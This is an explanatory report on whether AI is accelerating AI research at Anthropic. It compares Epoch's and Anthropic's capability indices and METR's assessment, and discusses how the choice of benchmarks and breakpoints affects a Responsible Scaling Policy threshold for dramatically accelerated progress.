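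Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: Epoch's general index, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate can't be determined from these data.

The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed steady progress. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test may have missed a change in the trend. But the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and training against those checks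 works well. A basket with more tasks like WeirdML's might have shown a smaller acceleration, or none.

### Anthropic's internal index

A change of slope has practical consequences at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which summarises the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

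Anthropic began reporting the pace of progress in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It measures that pace with the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring settings and ignores models that don't advance its own frontier. It then divides the slope after a chosen breakpoint by the slope before it.

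The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint. Such a wide range is to be expected with so few data points. Suppose the earlier trend was 14 points a year, and the latest model scores 5 points higher than the previous one, released two months earlier. That is a rate of 30 points a year, or 2.1 times the trend. If the latest score is 2 points too high, the true ratio is 1.3, and if it is 2 points too low, the true ratio is 3.

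To check its result, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date using only the data then available, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. To estimate the error bars, it refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. It still named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could determine the model's score precisely.

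Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward but that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research, although the company could not publish the details. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times that uplift, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra later estimated that an uplift of about tenfold might be enough, and noted that Anthropic staff were by then reporting about twelvefold. By Anthropic's April estimate, twelvefold would still be far too little. We can't tell from the slope which estimate is right, because both depend on assumptions about how research turns into progress.

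By August, the company's public position was that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same risk report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An index of this kind can't be used to distinguish 1.97 from 2, because with an earlier trend of 15 points a year, the two ratios differ by less than half a point a year, under a third of the error assumed above for a single link.

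In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### METR's assessment

Five days before that filing, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

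The main public measure is the AECI, and the result depends a good deal on how one analyses it.

| Analysis of the AECI | Rate since the break, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Estimate before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| A one-off jump with Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |

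The fourth figure comes from an Anthropic system card cited in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone would also fit a single step up at Mythos. The last figure comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a pseudonymous commenter refits METR's chart in several ways. The interval around the main estimate excludes 1.4 and 1.1, but other defensible analyses produce both, so the interval understates the real uncertainty. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of models and method.

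METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

The cause is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's break came only in late 2025. Anthropic's break also appears in Epoch's public index, so internal benchmarks didn't create it. On this view, Anthropic may simply have had the same one-time gain from reasoning training a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but it thinks AI now explains most of the faster pace.

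Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's conclusion rests on more than the index, but the index is the main part readers can examine, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

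### When a safety decision rests on a slope

The composition of the basket matters more for judging whether progress has doubled than for a ranking. Suppose software and mathematics ability both used to rise by 12 points a year, and now software rises by 30 and mathematics by 15. Whether overall progress has doubled then depends on the share of each in the basket.

| Share of software tests | Points a year now | Ratio to the earlier rate |
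|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.75 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 26.25 | 2.2 |

Every basket in the table is reasonable, so the ratio can fall below 2 without any cheating. Epoch AI found a gap between Claude's software and mathematics scores, so the mix of benchmarks could affect Anthropic's ratio in practice, although a constant advantage in software would change only the level of the index, not its slope. Anthropic says it uses the benchmarks it already tracks internally, which limits deliberate selection. But those benchmarks reflect what the company is trying to improve, and as they saturate, it has to keep choosing replacements while being bound by the threshold itself.

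Anthropic could fix the basket, the breakpoint and the set of models before it sees a new model's scores, and let an outside evaluator hold a second basket that the company doesn't choose. It would also have to decide in advance how to treat the uncertainty. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a rule that requires strong evidence of a doubling would not yet apply, while a rule that applies until the company can rule out a doubling would already be in force. The second rule suits a warning threshold better, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, while a missed acceleration leaves less time to prepare for much stronger models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar kind of judgement, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finding it plausible that they had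 already crossed the early-warning threshold.
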